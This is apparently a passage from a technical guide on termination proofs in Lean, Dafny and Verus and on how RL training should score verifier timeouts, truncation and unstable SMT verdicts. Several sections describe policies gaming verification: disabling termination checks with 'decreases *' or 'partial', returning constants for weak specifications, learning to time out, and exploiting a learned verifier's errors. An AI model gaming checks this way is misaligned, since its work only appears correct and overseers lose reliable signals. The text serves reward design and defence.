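From (48, 18) the algorithm goes to (18, 12), (12, 6) and (6, 0), so the answer is 6.

The first of the proof's two parts establishes partial correctness. Dividing a by b gives a = qb + r, where q is the quotient and r is the remainder. Any number that divides both a and b also divides r, and any number that divides both b and r also divides a. The pairs (a, b) and (b, r) therefore have the same common divisors, so each step of the algorithm preserves the greatest one. If the algorithm stops, it stops at a pair (d, 0), whose greatest common divisor is d, so d is also the greatest common divisor of the original pair.

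The termination measure is the second number of the pair. A remainder is always smaller than the divisor, so r < b and the second number falls at every step. It cannot fall below 0, so the number of steps is at most its starting value. From (48, 18), the program takes three steps, within the limit of 18.

A small mistake shows why both parts are necessary. Suppose the policy omits the division and replaces (a, b) with (b, a). The two pairs have the same common divisors, so the proof of partial correctness still works. But the algorithm now alternates between (48, 18) and (18, 48) forever. The termination proof fails because it requires 48 to be smaller than 18.

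### Termination checks in Lean, Dafny and Verus

Lean checks termination because its logic would otherwise be unsound. For example, a program defined by f(n) = f(n) + 1 calls itself forever. If Lean accepted this definition, a proof could use it as an equation and subtract f(n) from both sides to get 0 = 1, from which every theorem follows.

The simplest case is structural recursion, in which each recursive call works on a part of the original input. This function computes the length of a list:

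```
def len : List Nat → Nat
  | [] => 0
  | _ :: rest => len rest + 1
```

The call `len rest` works on the list without its first element. Every list is finite, so the calls must reach the empty list. Lean detects this pattern automatically.

Euclid's algorithm doesn't fit the pattern, because a remainder is not a part of the input in this sense. It needs well-founded recursion, in which the user names a measure and Lean requires a proof that the measure falls at each call:

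```
def euclid (a b : Nat) : Nat :=
  if h : b = 0 then a
  else euclid b (a % b)
termination_by b
decreasing_by exact Nat.mod_lt a (Nat.pos_of_ne_zero h)
```

The expression `a % b` is the remainder. The `termination_by` line sets b as the measure. The last line proves that `a % b` is smaller than b, using a library theorem about remainders. That theorem requires b to be positive, which follows from `h`, the fact that b is not 0.

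The measure does not have to be a single number, because "well-founded" means only that no sequence of values can fall forever. For example, someone reading a pile of books could use the pair (books left, pages left in this book). Reading a page lowers the second number. Finishing a book lowers the first number and may raise the second to any value, but the reading still has to end.

In Dafny, the measure goes in a `decreases` clause:

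```
function Euclid(a: nat, b: nat): nat
  decreases b
{
  if b == 0 then a else Euclid(b, a % b)
}
```

Here the SMT solver proves that `a % b` is smaller than b, so the policy only has to supply the measure. Dafny can often supply the measure too, and for a loop with the condition `i < n`, it tries n − i.

Zhao and colleagues give the same linear search in Verus, Lean, and Dafny. It looks through a sorted list for the first element at least as large as a target. The Verus version keeps two positions, `low` and `high`, and has the clause `decreases high - low`. Each pass either raises `low` by one or sets `high` equal to `low` and ends the search, so the difference always falls. The Lean version calls itself with the next position `i` and uses `seq.size - i`, the number of elements still to check, as its decreasing measure. The Dafny version has a loop like the one in Verus but no `decreases`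 clause, since Dafny infers the measure from the loop condition.

### Opting out of the check

Some useful programs are meant to run forever, such as a web server, which should keep answering requests until someone shuts it down. Lean and Dafny therefore let programmers turn off the termination check, and a policy could do the same to get a reward.

In Dafny, the clause `decreases *` removes the termination check, leaving only partial correctness. With this clause on both the method and its loop, the endless `Sort` method verifies. A method may contain a loop with this clause, or call a method that has it, only if its own header also has `decreases *`. A training system can therefore prevent the policy from removing the check by not letting it change the header.

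In Tan's first training run on Dafny, the software compared each program's preconditions and postconditions with the originals. It also searched for ways to bypass verification, such as `assume false` and `{:verify false}`. If it checked nothing else, a policy could have added `decreases *` to the header and earned the full reward with an endless loop. Tan doesn't report this shortcut from the run, but does report others, such as returning a constant when the specification was too weak. Tan's stricter definition of success also requires the policy to leave unchanged any termination clauses supplied with the task.

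Zhao and colleagues' instructions for Dafny don't list `decreases *` among the forbidden constructs, but they do forbid changing the main method's signature or specification. If the model follows them, Dafny's own rule prevents endless loops in the main method and any method it calls.

In Lean, the keyword `partial` before a definition turns off the termination check. Lean will run such a function, but proofs can't use its definition. This protects the logic, since no proof can use an equation like f(n) = f(n) + 1. It also makes `partial` a poor shortcut in most cases, because a policy that marks a non-terminating sorting function `partial` can't prove that its output is sorted.

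In Lean, a function's type can include its postcondition. A sorting function, for example, can return a list together with a guarantee that it is the sorted version of the input. If the function is marked `partial`, Lean requires only a proof that such a list exists. A policy could therefore prove that every list has a sorted version and then write a function that loops forever, and Lean would accept both. Zhao and colleagues' instructions for Lean forbid `partial`, as well as `unsafe`, which turns off more of Lean's checks.

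Some of the Lean files that Zhao and colleagues give to models contain definitions whose termination proof is just `sorry`, Lean's placeholder for a missing proof, and the model may leave it there. If a theorem depends on such a definition, a list of its axioms will show a missing proof even when the model's own work is complete. An automatic check for missing proofs would have to allow for these placeholders, or the benchmark's developers would have to replace them with proofs.

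### Halting programs that the checker rejects

A termination checker is sound if it accepts only programs that halt on every input. No sound checker accepts all such programs, even if programmers can supply any termination proof.

To see why, consider the accepted programs that take a natural number and return one. A computer can list them as f₁, f₂, f₃ and so on by running the checker on every program text with every candidate proof. Let g(n) = fₙ(n) + 1. A program can compute g(n) by going through the list to the nth entry, running that entry on n and adding 1. Each step ends because every program on the list halts, so the program for g halts on every input. But g is not on the list. If it were the kth entry, then g(k) would equal both fₖ(k) and fₖ(k) + 1. The checker therefore never accepts the program for g, even though that program always halts.

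Few people would want to write g, but the Collatz function shows that the difficulty can also arise with a very short program. Start with a positive whole number. If it is even, halve it, and if it is odd, multiply it by 3 and add 1. Stop on reaching 1. From 6, the sequence is 3, 10, 5, 16, 8, 4, 2, 1. In Lean, a function that counts the steps looks like this:

```
def collatz (n : Nat) : Nat :=
  if n ≤ 1 then 0
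  else if n % 2 = 0 then collatz (n / 2) + 1
  else collatz (3 * n + 1) + 1
```

Lean rejects this definition. The number n is not a termination measure, because it can increase, for example from 3 to 10. Starting from 27, the sequence peaks at 9,232 and takes 111 steps to reach 1. The number of remaining steps would be a measure if it were always finite, but proving that would mean proving the Collatz conjecture, that every starting number reaches 1. Blanchard, Briggs and colleagues (2025) call the conjecture notoriously hard in *Determination of the fifth Busy Beaver value*.

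This function would pass any ordinary test suite, since every starting number anyone has tried reaches 1. But a reward based on total correctness would give no credit until the policy proved the conjecture.

The policy could instead give the function a second input, a step budget that programmers call fuel. The fuel falls by one at each call, and the function returns "unknown" when it runs out. Lean accepts the new function at once, with the fuel as its termination measure, but the function now checks only whether n reaches 1 within the given number of steps. Fuel works like a time limit inside the program, except that it counts steps instead of seconds and so gives the same result on any computer.

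Most programs that a policy writes in training are more like Euclid's algorithm than like the Collatz function. The common problem with termination checking is that a correct program that always halts and has an easy termination measure gets no reward, because the policy fails to state the measure or to prove that it decreases.

### Proving that a program never halts

Although watching a program can't show that it never halts, a proof sometimes can. One way is to find a set of states that the program never leaves. Three conditions are enough:

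1. The starting state is in the set.
2. From any state in the set, the next step leads to another state in the set.
3. The program does not halt in any state in the set.

`countdown(7)` never halts because n is always odd. It starts at 7, subtracting 2 from an odd number leaves an odd number, and the loop stops only at 0, which is even. These three short checks are enough for a proof, even though n takes infinitely many values and never repeats one.

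The set may include states that the program never reaches, such as n = 9 here. This helps because the exact set of reachable states is often hard to describe, while a larger set may have a description as simple as "n is odd".

Such a set is a certificate of non-termination. With one, a training system could record a definite failure instead of an unknown outcome, and could treat non-terminating programs differently from slow ones. But no method finds a certificate for every non-terminating program, because such a method would solve the halting problem.

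### The fifth Busy Beaver number

A time limit can settle whether a program halts if we know the longest time that any halting program of its kind can run. The Busy Beaver numbers provide such limits for Turing machines, the simple computers that Turing used in his 1936 proof. A Turing machine moves along an endless tape, reading and writing one symbol at a time according to a table of rules, whose size depends on the number of states the machine can be in. The machines here use two symbols, 0 and 1, and start on a tape of zeros. The Busy Beaver number S(n) is the largest number of steps that any halting machine with n states takes.

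The first four values are 1, 6, 21 and 107. In 1989, Heiner Marxen and Jürgen Buntrock found a five-state machine that halts after 47,176,870 steps. Nobody knew whether another five-state machine ran longer before halting, so a machine still running after that many steps might have halted later or run forever. In 1990, the mathematician Allen Brady predicted that nobody would ever prove that 47,176,870 was the fifth value.

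Blanchard and colleagues, an online collaboration, used the proof assistant Coq to prove that running any five-state machine for 47,176,870 steps is enough to decide whether it halts. If a training task involved such machines, the software could run each one up to that limit and get a conclusive answer either way. At a billion steps per second, each run would take well under a second.

To find this limit, the collaboration had to prove that every machine that runs past it never halts, which running machines for a long time could not show. The proof covers 181,385,789 machines, which together represent all of the roughly 16.7 trillion possible rule tables. Each machine goes through a series of programs called deciders, each of which returns "halts", "does not halt" or "unknown". Almost all the deciders look for a set of states that the machine never leaves and in which it never halts, as in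 the proof for `countdown(7)`.

None of the deciders worked on thirteen machines, which needed individual proofs. One of these machines settles into a pattern that repeats forever, but only after more than 5.41 × 10⁵¹ steps, too many for anyone to discover the pattern by running the machine step by step. The Coq proof for another is almost 7,000 lines long. Coq can check the whole result in about 45 minutes on 13 processor cores.

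This approach fails from n = 6 onward, because S(6) is too large to serve as a time limit. It is greater than a tower of twos (2 to the power of 2 to the power of 2, and so on) whose height is itself the value of a tower of 65,536 twos. No program can compute S(n) for every n, because such a program would solve the halting problem.

Proving the exact sixth value would also require determining whether six-state machines such as Antihydra halt. Antihydra follows a rule much like Collatz's. It starts with 8, repeatedly replaces an even number x by 3x/2 and an odd one by (3x − 1)/2, and counts the even and odd numbers along the way. It halts if there are ever more than twice as many odd numbers as even ones. The estimated probability of this is about 10 to the power of −224 million, but in 2025 nobody had proved that it never happens.

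A proof can sometimes settle whether a larger machine halts when no practical time limit could. One machine with 744 states halts if and only if the Riemann hypothesis is false, so proving the hypothesis would also prove that the machine runs forever. Another machine, with 748 states, searches for a contradiction in the standard axioms of set theory and halts if it finds one. If the axioms are consistent, this machine never halts, but by Gödel's second incompleteness theorem the axioms cannot prove that, so a verifier that relied only on them could never certify it.

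## How is a verifier timeout scored?

Proof checkers and program verifiers can time out, just as test runs can, but with checkers and verifiers the slow part is the check itself, and a correct proof can be slow to check. The training software still has to give the rollout a reward after a timeout.

### Events that end in "unknown"

A Lean proof of a few lines can take minutes to check if one of its tactics starts a long automatic search. The tactic `nlinarith`, for example, tries to combine known inequalities into the desired one. If the search needs 70 seconds to succeed but the time limit is 60, the check ends without establishing whether the proof is correct.

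Lean also has an internal limit, counted in heartbeats (units of memory allocation) instead of seconds. When a proof exceeds that limit, Lean prints an error. Software that checks only for errors then records a rejection, although Lean hasn't found a mistake in the proof. A sample prompt from Kim and Yun sets the heartbeat limit to zero, which switches it off and leaves their 15-second time limit as the only one.

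In Dafny, the SMT solver can return "unknown" before it reaches any time limit. It does this on some conditions that multiply integer variables, and no algorithm can decide all such conditions. Dafny then reports that it could not prove the condition, even though the condition may be true.

The policy can also run out of tokens, because training software caps the length of a rollout and cuts off anything longer. The truncated text is not a complete proof, so a reward of 0 is correct for it. But a sound argument that needed another ten lines gets the same 0 as one sentence repeated over and over.

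Finally, the server that runs the verifier can fail. A lost connection is not evidence about the answer, because it was equally likely to happen on any other rollout. A crash does depend on the answer if the proof used up the checker's memory. Server failures can be rare. Milikic and colleagues collected 81,660 proof attempts from three public provers, with a limit of 180 seconds. Of these, 418 timed out and only 89 ended in some other exception.

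Penalizing a timeout or a truncated output might teach the policy to avoid slow tactics or write shorter text, but penalizing a lost connection only adds noise to training because the policy can't prevent it.

### Three treatments of the same group

Suppose that a policy makes eight attempts at a theorem. Two pass, Lean rejects four, and two time out. The software could score the timeouts as failures, leave them out of the update, or give them a reward between 0 and 1. The GRPO formula then produces these advantages:

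| Treatment of the timeouts | Each pass | Each failure | Each timeout |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score as failures | +1.73 | −0.58 | −0.58 |
| Leave out | +1.41 | −0.71 | none |
| Reward of 0.5 | +1.51 | −0.90 | +0.30 |

The first row is the usual result for two passes in eight. In the second row, only six rollouts remain, with a mean reward of 1/3. In the third, the mean is 0.375, so a timeout scored at 0.5 is better than average. The update then makes the timed-out attempts more likely, and the policy learns to time out.

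Whether an intermediate reward has this effect depends on the rest of the group. In a group of n rollouts with p passes and t timeouts, let each timeout earn a reward of c. Its advantage is positive if c is above the group's mean:

$$c > \frac{p + tc}{n}, \quad\text{or equivalently}\quad c > \frac{p}{n-t}$$

The right-hand fraction is the pass rate among the rollouts that got a verdict. Here it is 2/6, so a timeout reward of 0.5 encourages timeouts and a timeout reward of 0.25 discourages them. But for a harder theorem, with one pass and five failures, the fraction is 1/6, so a timeout reward of 0.25 also encourages timeouts.

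The worst case is a group with no passes. The threshold is then zero, and because the formula divides by the standard deviation, the size of the reward hardly matters. With six failures and two timeouts, each timeout gets an advantage of +1.73 whether its reward is 0.5 or 0.01. Two correct proofs in a group of eight would each get the same advantage. A policy trained this way would learn to produce timeouts on theorems it can't prove.

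Each treatment implies a guess about how likely a timed-out proof is to be correct. Scoring it as a failure assumes that probability is zero. Leaving it out is close to assuming that timed-out proofs are correct as often as the others in the group. If each timeout in the example received a reward of 1/3, its advantage would be zero, and the passes and failures would get +1.63 and −0.82. These are slightly larger in magnitude than the values in the second row because two rollouts at the mean reduce the standard deviation.

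### How often timed-out proofs are correct

Milikic and colleagues at EPFL measured how often timed-out proofs are valid, using a Lean prover with eight billion parameters. Of 24,576 rollouts from its training, 870 (3.5%) reached the 60-second limit without a verdict. Rechecking these with a 600-second limit settled 797, of which 463 (58.1%) were valid proofs. Among the rollouts that received a verdict within 60 seconds, 63.9% were valid.

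A timeout was only slight evidence against a proof. Between 53% and 62% of the timed-out proofs were correct, depending on whether we count the 73 unresolved cases as all invalid or all valid, so a reward of 0 was wrong for more than half of the timeouts.

The 463 errors are still only about 3% of the correct proofs in the sample. According to the theory that Gupta and Joshi summarise, if a verifier rejects correct answers at random and never accepts wrong ones, the learning signal shrinks in proportion to the share rejected, so a 3% loss would hardly be noticeable.

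But timeouts aren't random, because they affect proofs that are slow to check. Gupta and Joshi call such errors systematic and report that a policy can learn to work around them. They cite an experiment by Egashira and colleagues in which a policy began to answer in Chinese because the verifier rejected correct answers in English. A prover may similarly learn to write proofs that Lean can check quickly, which is usually welcome. It can't do this if every proof of a certain kind of theorem requires a long calculation. All its correct proofs of those theorems would then time out and earn no reward. In the survey, false negatives that cover a whole domain cause performance to level off.

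Waiting longer would remove most of these errors but slow training considerably. The sample of rollouts corresponds to 24 training steps, so the 73 unresolved proofs average about three per step. If the software rechecked each step's timeouts for up to 600 seconds before updating the policy, nearly every step would have to wait the full time. That would add more than half to the original step time of about 1,050 seconds, for the sake of 3.5% of the rollouts.

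### Timeouts as failures

The argument for scoring a timeout as a failure is that a proof has to be checkable to be useful. The policy can often make its proof checkable by splitting off a lemma or naming the library theorem it needs instead of starting a broad search. A reward of 0 for timeouts encourages this and gives the policy no benefit from stalling.

Scoring a timeout as 0 penalizes long correct proofs, most heavily when the theorem is easy. If six of eight rollouts pass and two time out, each timeout gets an advantage of −1.73, three times the penalty in the earlier example. But a policy that proves the theorem this reliably probably proved it in the timed-out attempts too. When the theorem is hard, the only correct proof among eight may time out. Every reward is then 0 and the policy learns nothing, though the proof would have had an advantage of +2.65 if the verifier had finished.

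Kim and Yun trained STP-Lean, a seven-billion-parameter prover, with verifier time limits of 5, 10, 15 and 30 seconds, and compared the results on miniF2F (mostly competition problems) and ProofNet (undergraduate mathematics). The 5-second limit gave the worst results because even fairly simple proofs often exceeded it, so too few attempts earned a reward. The other limits did much better. The 15-second limit was best overall, and the 10-second limit also sometimes beat the 30-second one.

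A shorter limit produces more false negatives, but Kim and Yun suggest that it could still help because it favours concise, standard proofs and the habit of writing them carries over to new theorems. They did not test this hypothesis separately. A small difference between 15 and 30 seconds could also be chance, since repeated evaluations elsewhere in the paper have standard deviations of up to one percentage point. The poor result at 5 seconds has a more obvious cause.

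According to the paper's appendix, the software treated timed-out proofs as failures, with a reward of zero for the proof and for each of its tactics. The discussion of this experiment describes the effect as "discarding" overly complex proofs, but the software still included them in the update. A rejected proof also received a penalty of 0.05 or 0.1 for each tactic, so its total reward was slightly lower than that of a timed-out proof.

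Milikic and colleagues compared training with verifier time limits of 13 and 60 seconds and found that the longer limit gave better results. Both runs started from the same prover, which solved 53.8% of the miniF2F problems with one attempt each. After one pass through about 21,800 training problems, the prover trained with the 60-second limit solved 62.4% and the one trained with the 13-second limit solved 59.8%. With 32 attempts per problem, the figures were 71.3% and 69.7%. The final tests allowed 180 seconds per proof, much longer than the 13-second limit used in training the weaker prover.

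This comparison trained both provers for the same number of steps, but a step took about 720 seconds with the 13-second limit and 1,050 seconds with the longer one. Given the same number of hours, the 13-second run could have taken almost 50% more steps, which might have closed some of the gap.

A time limit in seconds doesn't carry over from one system to another. Thirteen seconds was too short in one experiment, while 15 seconds was best in the other, but the two setups differed. Kim and Yun capped outputs at 1,024 tokens, whereas Milikic and colleagues allowed up to 30,720, which leaves room for much longer proofs. The hardware and the number of checks running at once also differed. Instead of copying a published limit, a developer could recheck a sample of timeouts with a much longer one, as the EPFL researchers did, to see how many correct proofs the current limit excludes.

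### Timeouts left out of the update

Leaving timeouts out avoids punishing correct proofs, but it also removes the incentive to write proofs that can be checked in time. In the example, a rejected proof gets an advantage of −0.71 and a timed-out proof gets none. The policy therefore does better when a wrong proof times out than when it is rejected, and it could cause timeouts by adding a slow tactic to any doubtful proof.

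The mathematics shows what this kind of training aims at. Let R be the reward, and let C be the event that a rollout finishes, with P(C) its probability. If unfinished rollouts earn 0, the average reward is

$$\mathbb{E}[R] = P(C)\cdot \mathbb{E}[R \mid C]$$

The second factor is the average reward among finished rollouts. Training that ignores unfinished rollouts improves only this factor. A policy that finishes 90% of its rollouts and gets half of those right succeeds in 45% of all rollouts. A policy that finishes 10% and gets 80% of those right succeeds in only 8%, but it scores higher when unfinished rollouts are ignored.

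*EasyPPO* (Zhou, Mang and colleagues, 2026) reports this happening in training. The experiments used Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), which compares a rollout's reward with the prediction of a second model, the critic, rather than with the rewards of its group, as GRPO does. The critic learns to estimate the expected reward. The policy, a nine-billion-parameter model, wrote programs for open-ended coding problems with a limit of 32,768 tokens. In one run, the software excluded truncated rollouts when training both the policy and the critic. The average score of the finished programs rose, but the share of truncated rollouts approached 100%, so the overall score stayed low.

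Keeping the truncated rollouts in both the policy and critic updates didn't work well either, because the reward collapsed repeatedly. The most stable of the three runs left them out of the policy update but kept them in the critic update. It also had the highest overall score, although truncation jumped and the reward fell around step 160.

The critic matters because it sets the baseline, the value that the software subtracts from each reward. If the policy learns only from finished rollouts and the baseline is b, the expected update is

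$$P(C)\,\nabla \mathbb{E}[R \mid C] + \big(\mathbb{E}[R \mid C] - b\big)\,\nabla P(C)$$

where ∇ stands for the direction in which a change to the policy's parameters most increases the quantity after it. The first term improves the finished rollouts, and the second makes finishing more likely. A critic that has seen only finished rollouts predicts b = E[R | C], which makes the second term zero. A critic that has also seen the truncated ones, with their low rewards, predicts a lower b, and the pressure to finish returns.

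The same adjustment is possible in GRPO, where the group's average is the baseline. In the group of eight, the software could count the two timeouts as zeros when it computes the mean and standard deviation but not update the policy on them. The passes then get +1.73 and the failures −0.58, as in the first row of the table. These advantages add up to about +1.15, so on balance the update makes finished attempts more likely and timeouts less likely. If the software also leaves the timeouts out of the mean and standard deviation, the advantages add up to zero and the update no longer has this effect.

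The *EasyPPO* experiment involved programs that hit a token limit, but the algebra is the same for proofs that hit a time limit. How fast the problem would develop in a prover is uncertain, because a policy controls the length of its text more directly than the time Lean takes to check it.

### Truncated outputs

Researchers have studied token limits much more than verifier timeouts, mostly in training on mathematics problems with numerical answers. *DAPO* (2025), which describes a widely used variant of GRPO, treats the usual penalty for truncated outputs as a source of noise because it can punish sound reasoning just for being long. One of its two remedies is masking, also called overlong filtering, which removes truncated outputs from the update.

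Whether masking helps seems to depend on the token limit. *AceReason-Nemotron 1.1* (2025), a report on a seven-billion-parameter reasoning model, compares masking with a negative reward at four successive stages of training on mathematics. At the first stage, with a limit of about 8,000 tokens, roughly 30% of the outputs were initially too long, and masking helped noticeably. It helped less at 16,000 tokens and made almost no difference at 24,000. At 32,000 tokens, the negative reward was better. The model scored 71.4% with the negative reward and 70.2% with masking on the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition, and 48.0% and 45.1% respectively on a recent version of the coding benchmark LiveCodeBench.

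The AIME difference is small, given that such a score has a standard deviation of about 0.7 points according to the report. But the negative reward also did better than masking on the other three benchmarks. The report's explanation is that the penalty taught the model to reason more concisely and so to finish within the limit. The model trained with the penalty stayed ahead even when the limit at test time was raised to 64,000 tokens.

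These results make sense if outputs tend to be truncated for different reasons at different limits. A limit of 8,000 tokens cuts off many sound solutions, so penalizing a truncated output is often a mistake. By 32,000 tokens, most sound solutions have ended, and more of the outputs still cut off would not have reached a solution. *Part I: Tricks or Traps?* (2025), which compares common training techniques on Qwen models, similarly reports that masking clearly helped at 8,000 tokens but mainly removed unproductive outputs at higher limits.

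*DAPO*'s other remedy is a gradual penalty that starts some distance below the length limit and grows with each further token. If the penalty rises evenly from 0 to 1 over the last 2,048 tokens before the limit, a correct answer that ends halfway through that range earns 0.5 instead of 1.

Neither remedy is reliable. *VL Norm* (2025) tested both on a small model that solves arithmetic puzzles, and neither improved the results. Masking produced the longest outputs, probably because excessive length was no longer penalized. The gradual penalty produced the shortest, which left the model less room to explore.

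*Spark-Prover-X1* (Zhou, Lei and colleagues, 2025) describes a Lean prover from the Chinese company iFlytek, trained with GRPO on groups of 16 rollouts. Outputs over the token limit were excluded from both the group average and the update. Exclusion alone would remove the pressure to finish, but a gradual length penalty restored some of it. The reward was 1 if Lean verified the complete proof and 0 otherwise. By that rule, a proof that fits within the token limit but takes too long to check earns 0 and, unlike an overlong output, still counts in the group average.

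### Intermediate rewards and predicted verdicts

An intermediate reward makes the most sense when an unfinished check has produced some evidence. A program that passes nine tests and times out on the tenth is more promising than one that fails all ten, and some systems give partial credit for the tests passed. A flat reward for every timeout lacks this justification. Its effect depends on how hard the theorem is, as the group of eight shows, and it does the most harm when no attempt succeeds.

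Even a small difference in reward can have a large effect. The training settings of Milikic and colleagues include a penalty of 0.02 for a verification timeout. If the software subtracts this from a reward of 0, the effect in the group of eight is slight, with advantages of −0.56 for a failure and −0.61 for a timeout. But if six rollouts fail, two time out and none pass, the GRPO formula gives −1.73 to each timeout and +0.58 to each failure. The update then reinforces wrong proofs merely because Lean rejected them before the time limit. To keep the effect of a small penalty small, a designer has to leave out the division by the standard deviation or skip groups in which no rollout passed.

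A better-informed alternative is to predict each proof's verdict. Milikic and colleagues trained two language models on 4.84 million Lean programs with known verdicts. The first model predicts whether Lean will accept a proof. If it predicts acceptance, the second predicts the messages Lean would print, and the software accepts the proof only if these contain no error. Of the 463 valid proofs that had timed out, the software accepted 371 (80.1%).

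In training, the researchers ran Lean and the two models side by side. When the models finished, after about 90 seconds, the software kept the Lean verdicts that had arrived, for about 43% of the rollouts, and used predictions for the rest. Each step took 31% less time than with Lean alone and a 60-second limit. The resulting prover solved 62.2% of the miniF2F problems with one attempt and 72.4% with 32 attempts, compared with 62.4% and 71.3% after training with Lean alone.

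Unlike a timeout scored as 0, a prediction can reward an invalid proof. The share of invalid proofs that the pair accepted rose from 17.8% at step 25 to 28.9% at step 250, which suggests that the policy was learning to exploit the pair's mistakes. A much smaller model, used as the only predictor, was accepting 99.6% of invalid proofs by step 250. Most of these predictions replaced checks that Lean would have finished within 60 seconds. If the software used them only for the 3.5% of rollouts that reach the full limit, the policy would have far fewer mistakes to exploit, but training would be no faster than with Lean alone.

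## Does the same answer always get the same verdict?

Timeouts can change a verdict even when the answer stays the same. Suppose Lean needs 50 seconds to check a correct proof on an idle machine, and the time limit is 60 seconds. If dozens of other checks are using the same processors and memory, the check may take 70 seconds, and the proof gets a reward of 0 instead of 1. Changes to the solver, the library or the order of the lines in a file can also turn a pass into a failure.

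### Why verdicts vary

A deterministic counter measures work instead of time, so server load doesn't change the verdict. Examples are Lean's heartbeats and Z3's resource limit, which counts the solver's elementary operations. With a counter, the same input, software version and settings always give the same verdict, but a correct proof that needs slightly more than the limit fails every time. The count for a given proof can also change between versions of Lean or Z3.

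A library update can change the verdict on a proof because proofs refer to library theorems by name. The Lean version of Euclid's algorithm in an earlier section uses the theorem `Nat.mod_lt`. If a later release renamed it, Lean would reject the proof, although the mathematics would still be right. Updates can also affect automatic tactics. For example, `simp` simplifies a goal with whatever facts the library marks as simplification rules, so a new rule can leave a different goal from the one the next line of the proof was written for. A policy that learned from proofs written for an old library version will make such mistakes until training or a newer set of examples corrects them.

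SMT solvers, on which Dafny and Verus rely, are sensitive to much smaller changes. Dafny sends the solver a query, a list of assertions made up of the known facts and the claim that the desired condition is false. If the solver shows that these assertions contradict each other, it has proved the condition. The search can take exponentially long in the worst case, so the solver uses heuristics, or rules of thumb, to choose which case to try next. *Towards SMT Solver Stability via Input Normalization* (Amrollahi, Preiner and colleagues, 2024) reports that solvers typically break ties by the order in which declarations and assertions appear. Moving a function within the file can therefore change the solver's search, and so can changing the random seed, the number that determines the solver's random choices.

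The choice of solver also affects the verdict. In *Sundance*, Shah, Jones and colleagues (2026) compared several solvers on 4,086 queries from Verus projects, with a limit of 60 seconds per query. Z3 solved 99.8%, cvc5 95.3%, their own solver Sundance 90.2% and Alt-Ergo 82.8%. When Z3 also had to write out a proof of each answer, its share fell to 97.7%. As Shah and colleagues point out, Z3's lead is partly a selection effect. The projects' developers had used Z3 and would have rewritten any code it couldn't verify. A policy's first attempts haven't been filtered this way, so Z3 probably fails to verify a larger share of the correct ones.

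### Can Lean's kernel always finish?

A program can always check a proof that writes out every step, but Lean's proofs leave out calculations. To prove 2 + 2 = 4, you only have to state that the two sides are equal by definition. Lean's kernel then unfolds the definition of addition and finds that both sides come to 4. Expressions that agree in this way are called definitionally equal, and the kernel may have to test for definitional equality many times in one proof.

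Mario Carneiro, who has studied Lean's logic in detail, argues that no program can decide definitional equality in every case. The argument in Carneiro's lecture *Lean4Lean* (2024) reduces the halting problem to it:

1. Choose any Turing machine M. For each n, a program can find out whether M is still running after n steps.
2. Define a function f by f(n) = f(n + 1) if M is still running after n steps, and f(n) = 0 otherwise.
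3. Lean would normally reject f, because n goes up and nothing goes down. But suppose a theorem has the false assumption that counting up from 0 must eventually end. Under that assumption, f provably terminates, and Lean accepts it.
4. Ask whether f(0) is definitionally equal to 0. If M halts, unfolding f eventually gives 0. If M never halts, the unfolding goes on forever.

A program that always answered the last question would solve the halting problem. (One of the slides reverses the condition, as if f(0) came to 0 when M never halts.) The argument is not yet a formal proof. In *Can we prove the Lean type checker is undecidable in lean?* (2025), an online discussion that Eric Vergo started, Carneiro says a formal version would have to show that the equality fails when M doesn't halt, and calls this a very hard theorem. Carneiro adds that type checking is undecidable in Lean for the "wrong"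 reasons, since it is decidable in very similar systems such as Coq.

Definitional equality is still semi-decidable, because a program could list every possible chain of steps and stop at one that connects the two expressions. But a kernel that has to finish must test for a narrower relation. Any two expressions that Lean's kernel accepts as equal are equal in the full theory, but the kernel misses some equalities. For instance, it may confirm that a equals b and that b equals c, but not that a equals c. The user can repair the proof by adding b as an intermediate step.

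A reward based on the kernel can therefore give false negatives even without a time limit. These seem to be very rare. Van Doorn (2019), a mathematician who works with Lean, had never come across one. Carneiro's *Lean4Lean* describes a second kernel, written in Lean itself, that stops after 1,000 nested calls of certain functions. That limit was high enough to check all of Mathlib, Lean's main mathematical library, though Mathlib too is a filtered sample, because its contributors rewrite proofs that Lean rejects. Kernels can also differ from one another. Lean Kernel Arena's test page *sonanoda* lists an experimental kernel that accepts 100 of 102 valid proofs and rejects all 49 invalid ones.

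Carneiro also gives a short example, based on work by Thierry Coquand and Andreas Abel, in which the test for definitional equality never ends. Lean's standard kernel has time and depth limits in many places but not everywhere. Training software therefore needs its own limit outside the kernel, even if Lean's internal counters stop most of the checks that run too long.

### How unstable are SMT solvers?

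In 2023, Zhou, Bosamiya and colleagues published Mariposa, a tool for measuring how much a solver's verdict depends on irrelevant details. It makes many versions of a query by renaming symbols, reordering assertions and changing the random seed, none of which alters the right answer. A query is stable if the solver succeeds on nearly all versions, unsolvable if it succeeds on hardly any, and unstable otherwise. Mariposa revealed instability in Z3 and cvc5 on queries from large projects in Dafny and F\*, a similar language.

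The amount of instability varies from one verifier to another. *Tunable Automation in Automated Program Verification* (2025) applies Mariposa to Verus, which has a reputation for stability. In one project, none of the 363 original queries was unstable. In another, 5 of the 1,472 original queries (0.34%) were unstable, and the number rose to 21 (1.43%) in a minimized version of the code.

Dafny and Verus accept a program only if the solver proves every condition, so even rare instability adds up. If a correct program has 20 conditions and each has an independent 1% chance of timing out, the program fails to verify about 18% of the time.

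Evans, Hansen and Shorter tested more kinds of queries in *Quantifying SMT Solver Instability for Formal Verification* (October 2026). They ran Z3 and cvc5 on 60,000 queries that differed from the originals only in the order of their assertions. The originals came from bounded model checking (which searches a program's possible states for errors up to some depth), symbolic execution (which follows a program's paths with symbols in place of inputs) and an annual solver competition. They took two samples from each source, a random one and a "hard" one made up of queries on which at least one of the solvers had timed out.

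Evans and colleagues measured instability by the coefficient of variation, the standard deviation of the running times divided by their mean. Suppose that a solver takes 1 second on nine orderings of a query and 41 seconds on the tenth. The mean is 5 seconds and the standard deviation is 12, so the coefficient is 2.4. They called a query unstable if the coefficient was at least 1 with 95% confidence, a threshold they acknowledge is arbitrary. When some orderings timed out, the running times were incomplete, so they used a version of Mariposa's rule, under which a query was unstable if the share of orderings solved was clearly between 5% and 95%.

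| Source of the queries | Sample | Unstable for Z3 | Unstable for cvc5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model checking | random | 8% | 6% |
| Model checking | hard | 29% | 9% |
| Competition | random | 5% | 6% |
| Competition | hard | 14% | 12% |
| Symbolic execution | random | 0% | 9% |
| Symbolic execution | hard | 1% | 7% |

The highest figure, 29%, is for queries chosen because a solver had already timed out on them, which favours unstable ones. The random samples better represent ordinary queries. Training queries differ from ordinary ones, though, because training is most useful on problems the policy solves only sometimes, and many of these may also be hard for the solver.

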